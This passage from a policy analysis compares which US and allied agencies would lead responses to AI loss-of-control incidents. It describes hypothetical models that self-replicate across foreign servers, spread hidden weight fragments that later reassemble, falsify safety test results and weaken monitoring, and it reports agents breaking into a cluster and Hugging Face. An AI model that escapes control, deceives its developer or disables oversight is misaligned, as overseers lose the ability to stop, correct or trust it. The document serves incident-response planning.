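Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and set it up as an agent on rented servers. The agent then goes beyond what the thieves wanted and starts copies of itself on computers in Brazil, Germany and Russia, which it pays for with money it has earned online. The thieves can no longer stop it, and neither can the company that built the model.

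The operators of the computers running each copy are now the people who can stop it. In the first hours, officials have to find those operators, explain the problem and persuade them to suspend the right accounts. A very large model needs many expensive chips, so its copies would probably be in data centres, where an operator can cut off a customer within minutes. A smaller model could run on ordinary office computers, where its copies would be far harder to find. The original developer could still help by describing how the model behaves and what its network traffic looks like.

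The theft gives the FBI a crime to investigate. Over the next few days it could obtain warrants for servers in the United States and ask foreign police to act on those abroad. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, keep contact points open day and night for urgent requests. Brazil and Germany are members, but Russia and China are not. If the agent had come from a legally downloaded open-weight model, the FBI might have to rely on crimes connected with the agent's later actions, such as break-ins, and would face the problem of intent again.

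Such cooperation can remove a harmful program from thousands of computers, but it can take months. By January 2025 the FBI, working with French police, had deleted PlugX, a spying program linked to Chinese state hackers, from about 4,200 computers in the United States. The FBI had obtained the first of its nine warrants in August 2024. The investigators could use PlugX's built-in command for deleting itself, an advantage they would not have with an AI model.

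Officials would have to keep searching in the following months, since one surviving copy could start more. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that splits its weights across many people's devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system when it finds reports that the authorities are relaxing their restrictions. Though hypothetical, the example is a good reason not to declare such an incident over as soon as the visible copies have stopped.

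The FBI is best placed to lead while the copies of the AI system are in the United States or countries that will help. If the copies are on servers in Russia, Cyber Command might be able to disrupt those servers with approval from the president or the defense secretary, and the NSA could help find them. The White House should decide whether to warn Moscow first, because the FBI, the military and the State Department would each have a legitimate interest in the decision and none could give the others orders.

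### Sabotage inside the developer's own network

In the fourth scenario, a developer uses a model to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. Over several weeks, the model secretly changes test results to make its successor look safer than it is. It also weakens the monitoring software that might have caught it. Since nobody outside the company has lost anything, outsiders have no reason to call the police.

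The developer must do all the work in the first hours. It must halt the model, preserve the logs and stop using any results the model could have altered. It should also avoid using the same model to investigate, which may be hard if the company relies on that model for most of its coding. A halt system that depends on monitoring would be less useful than usual, because the model has weakened the monitoring.

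Over the next few days, somebody has to trace everything the model touched. If its work has gone into a product already on sale, the problem now affects the public as well as the company. In the following months, an outside expert should check the company's conclusion that the sabotage has stopped, because the model corrupted the company's own tests. CAISI is the natural American candidate for both stages. It could compare the successor's behaviour with the altered results and perhaps rerun the original tests. However, it could do this work only if the developer invited it.

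This scenario may fit the state reporting laws more easily than the Hugging Face break-in does, even though it has no outside victim. New York and Illinois share California's clause on models that deceive their developers. A model that falsifies safety results during ordinary work clearly does so outside any test of deception, so the main dispute would be whether the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena think that condition would be the hardest to meet in the Hugging Face case. Here, the developer would find it harder to deny the greater risk if the model had hidden a dangerous ability in its successor.

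In California, a developer could take up to 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, and the report would go to an emergency office that could do little except pass it on. Some states also require developers to submit assessments of how they use models internally. As Arnold and Llerena point out, some state laws limit officials' ability to share these assessments, so useful evidence could stay with an agency that has nobody to interpret it.

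An employee might be a faster source. California's law protects certain staff who tell state or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But the employee would have to decide which federal office to call, and CAISI is not an obvious choice for someone who has never worked with it.

A real case of this kind could easily remain secret. CNAS (2026) warns that the incidents the public hears about may be only "the tip of the iceberg". In July, OpenAI's agents took over one of the company's research clusters, and the public might never have learned of it if agents from the same tests had not also broken into Hugging Face.

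### The best-placed bodies compared

The next table shows who could act at each stage of the four scenarios without a new law. "Best placed" means the strongest available candidate, which may still be too weak for the job.

| Scenario | First hours | First days | Following months | Best placed today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A test model enters another company | CISA helps the victim and the FBI traces the intruder | CAISI reads the logs if the developer agrees | Congress can demand records, but no federal body decides on a restart | CISA |
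| 2. A popular agent destroys data | The developer halts it and CISA warns customers | CISA and industry regulators organise recovery; Commerce can restrict the model | Regulators and courts deal with the consequences | CISA, or Commerce if the developer refuses to act |
| 3. Copies spread across several countries | Computer operators suspend accounts, with help from the FBI and CISA | The FBI and foreign police act where they can, and Cyber Command might act elsewhere | The FBI and its partners search for remaining copies | FBI, with the NSA and Cyber Command for hostile countries |
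| 4. A model sabotages its developer | Only the developer can act | CAISI helps if invited | CAISI checks the repairs if invited | CAISI |

The answer would be different in Europe for the later stages. In the second scenario, the AI Office could lead once a developer refused to cooperate. It might also investigate the fourth scenario if the developer sold models in the EU, although the AI Act's research exemption could hinder the investigation.

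Britain's technology department could stay in charge throughout the second and fourth scenarios, with AISI's advice. In the first and third, the National Cyber Security Centre would probably start the response and have to hand over later. The department would have no more power over an American developer than CISA has.

### What published plans say about leadership

The best-known plans for such emergencies give more detail on which tasks to perform than on who should be in charge. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), divides its main recommendations among developers, AI safety institutes and government departments. Developers would prepare fast containment measures and practise raising the alarm. Governments would consider compulsory reporting, protect whistleblowers and track computing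 resources. The safety institutes would help coordinate across borders and work on containment research.

That division of labour is close to the one in the table, where no body performs well at every stage. It does not specify who would settle a disagreement, for instance if CISA wanted a model stopped immediately and CAISI wanted to study it for another hour. Somani and colleagues also point out that nobody has set clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. In the third scenario, the FBI might treat the first stolen copy as an ordinary theft. Without a threshold, days could pass before anyone told the White House that the copies were multiplying.

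Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework comes closer to a rule for leadership by matching the seriousness of an incident to the level of official who must approve the response. It has three classes:

- **Class 0** covers measures that disrupt no more than one data centre, which a developer may be able to take without outside help.
- **Class 1** covers shutting down groups of computers or parts of a country's networks.
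- **Class 2** covers widespread emergency shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure, and requires approval at the highest political level.

The threshold for each class should roughly match the damage the measures themselves would cause. For example, officials should not shut down a region's internet connections to stop an agent that is deleting one company's files.

The first, second and fourth scenarios need only Class 0 measures, so an agency can manage them. They are probably not losses of control in the framework's strict sense, because the developer can still switch the model off. The third scenario could move into Class 1 if suspending individual accounts failed. None of the candidates in the first table has clear authority to close whole data centres or sections of the American internet, so the decision would quickly reach the president. The lead agency would then advise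 on the decision and carry it out.

The framework also distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system works against its operators. Accidents call for circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that pause stock trading during a crash. In the second scenario, a limit on how many files an agent can delete in a minute would help before anyone could contact CISA. Regulators are the obvious choice to require such limits in advance.

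A system that resists control calls for deliberate steps that stay in place until someone has verified that the danger is over. Gruetzemacher thinks that preparing for these steps requires approval at the level of national security. This fits the third scenario well. It fits the fourth less well because, although a model that sabotages its developer is resisting control, the people most likely to understand it are at CAISI. The framework leaves detection and verification for later work, so it does not explain who would decide which kind of incident was under way. Gruetzemacher also acknowledges that a country could manage a major cross-border incident only by cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

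*Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Hugging Face incident exposed deep flaws in developers' cybersecurity and in government oversight of AI. A short summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, also titled *Out of Bounds*, lists the commentary's main recommendations as enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during tests, and stronger evaluation requirements. Enforceable standards would make the first scenario less likely, and mandatory reporting could reveal the fourth if it covered a developer's internal work. These are tasks for a regulator, and the federal government has none for frontier developers. The recommendations would not give the freight company someone to contact during an incident on a Saturday night.

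Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for powers to investigate serious incidents and for "well-defined government response capabilities" before the next one, speaking at an event CSIS held with LawAI on the day it published Mehta's commentary. A month earlier, Arnold and Llerena had argued that the federal government will often be the central actor when an incident threatens national security, since states lack the resources and expertise. Their argument is persuasive for all four scenarios, but it doesn't identify which federal body should lead. CNAS (2025) had recommended stronger connections between the agencies that would respond, which would help in every row of the table but would not settle who makes the final decision.

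### If speed counts for more than legal power

The choices above give roughly equal weight to how quickly a body can act and what it can compel. If speed matters more, the case for CISA is stronger in the first two scenarios. CISA can begin helping a victim with a phone call, while a warrant or an export control needs lawyers and a senior official's approval. CISA would then be the better choice in the second scenario even if the developer was reluctant, because customers can disconnect the agent themselves once they know about the danger.

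Prioritising legal power would favour the FBI in the first scenario and the Commerce Department in the second. The FBI would lead in the third either way, since it has staff on duty overnight and can obtain warrants. CAISI would still lead in the fourth because there is no better American candidate. It is neither fast nor powerful, but a faster agency would have little advantage unless the developer gave it access.

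A government body's speed probably matters more than its power to give orders once an agent has started harming outsiders, because developers then have strong reasons to stop it themselves. OpenAI began shutting down its tests on the day an alert revealed its agents' activity inside the company's own network. The power to give orders matters more before and after the harm. OpenAI already knew of trouble when it let a test continue on 27 June and when it resumed testing on 7 July. Hearing from an official sooner would not have changed either decision unless the official had the power to overrule the company. An official would need the same power when a company wants to restart a model before anyone outside has checked the repair.

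### If nobody knows the cause

RAND has tested how officials might respond when they cannot tell who or what is behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which current and former officials, researchers and others played senior members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks were under way around the world. The players had to advise the president, and learned only in the second half, set a week later, that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading.

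Their preferred responses depended heavily on the suspected culprit. If they suspected China, they saw an act of war and wanted to stop China from moving against Taiwan. If they suspected a rogue AI system, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, so an agency that guessed wrong in the first hours could make the right response much harder later.

The players also looked for steps that would make sense whatever the cause, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. CISA can help strengthen defences, but isolating data centres would often depend on the companies that own them. The players also thought the government had little ability to shut down the physical systems at risk, such as robots and vehicles. The four role-playing exercises show how easily a dispute about the cause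 could delay or distort a decision about containment. They cannot show which response would work in reality, and most players in three of them were researchers or other analysts.

CISA would still be the best choice in the first two scenarios if the cause was unknown. A victim needs much the same help whether the intruder is a criminal or an AI agent, and a firm losing its files has to disconnect whatever is deleting them. In the third scenario, the FBI would keep the lead at home, but the NSA would matter more at the start because it could help rule out a foreign government. The military should need better evidence before disrupting servers abroad, unless the danger was too urgent to wait for it.

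The fourth scenario changes the most. Altered files and disabled monitoring inside an AI company look like the work of a dishonest employee or a foreign spy, so the company would probably call the FBI instead of CAISI. That would be reasonable, since the FBI can investigate both possibilities and CAISI can investigate neither. But FBI agents might spend weeks interviewing staff while the model kept altering results. The players in RAND's exercises wanted the government to be able to analyse an AI model quickly, but were unsure whether to build that ability inside government or borrow it from AI companies. In this case, the obvious company to borrow it from would be the victim, but the model would already have corrupted that company's tools.
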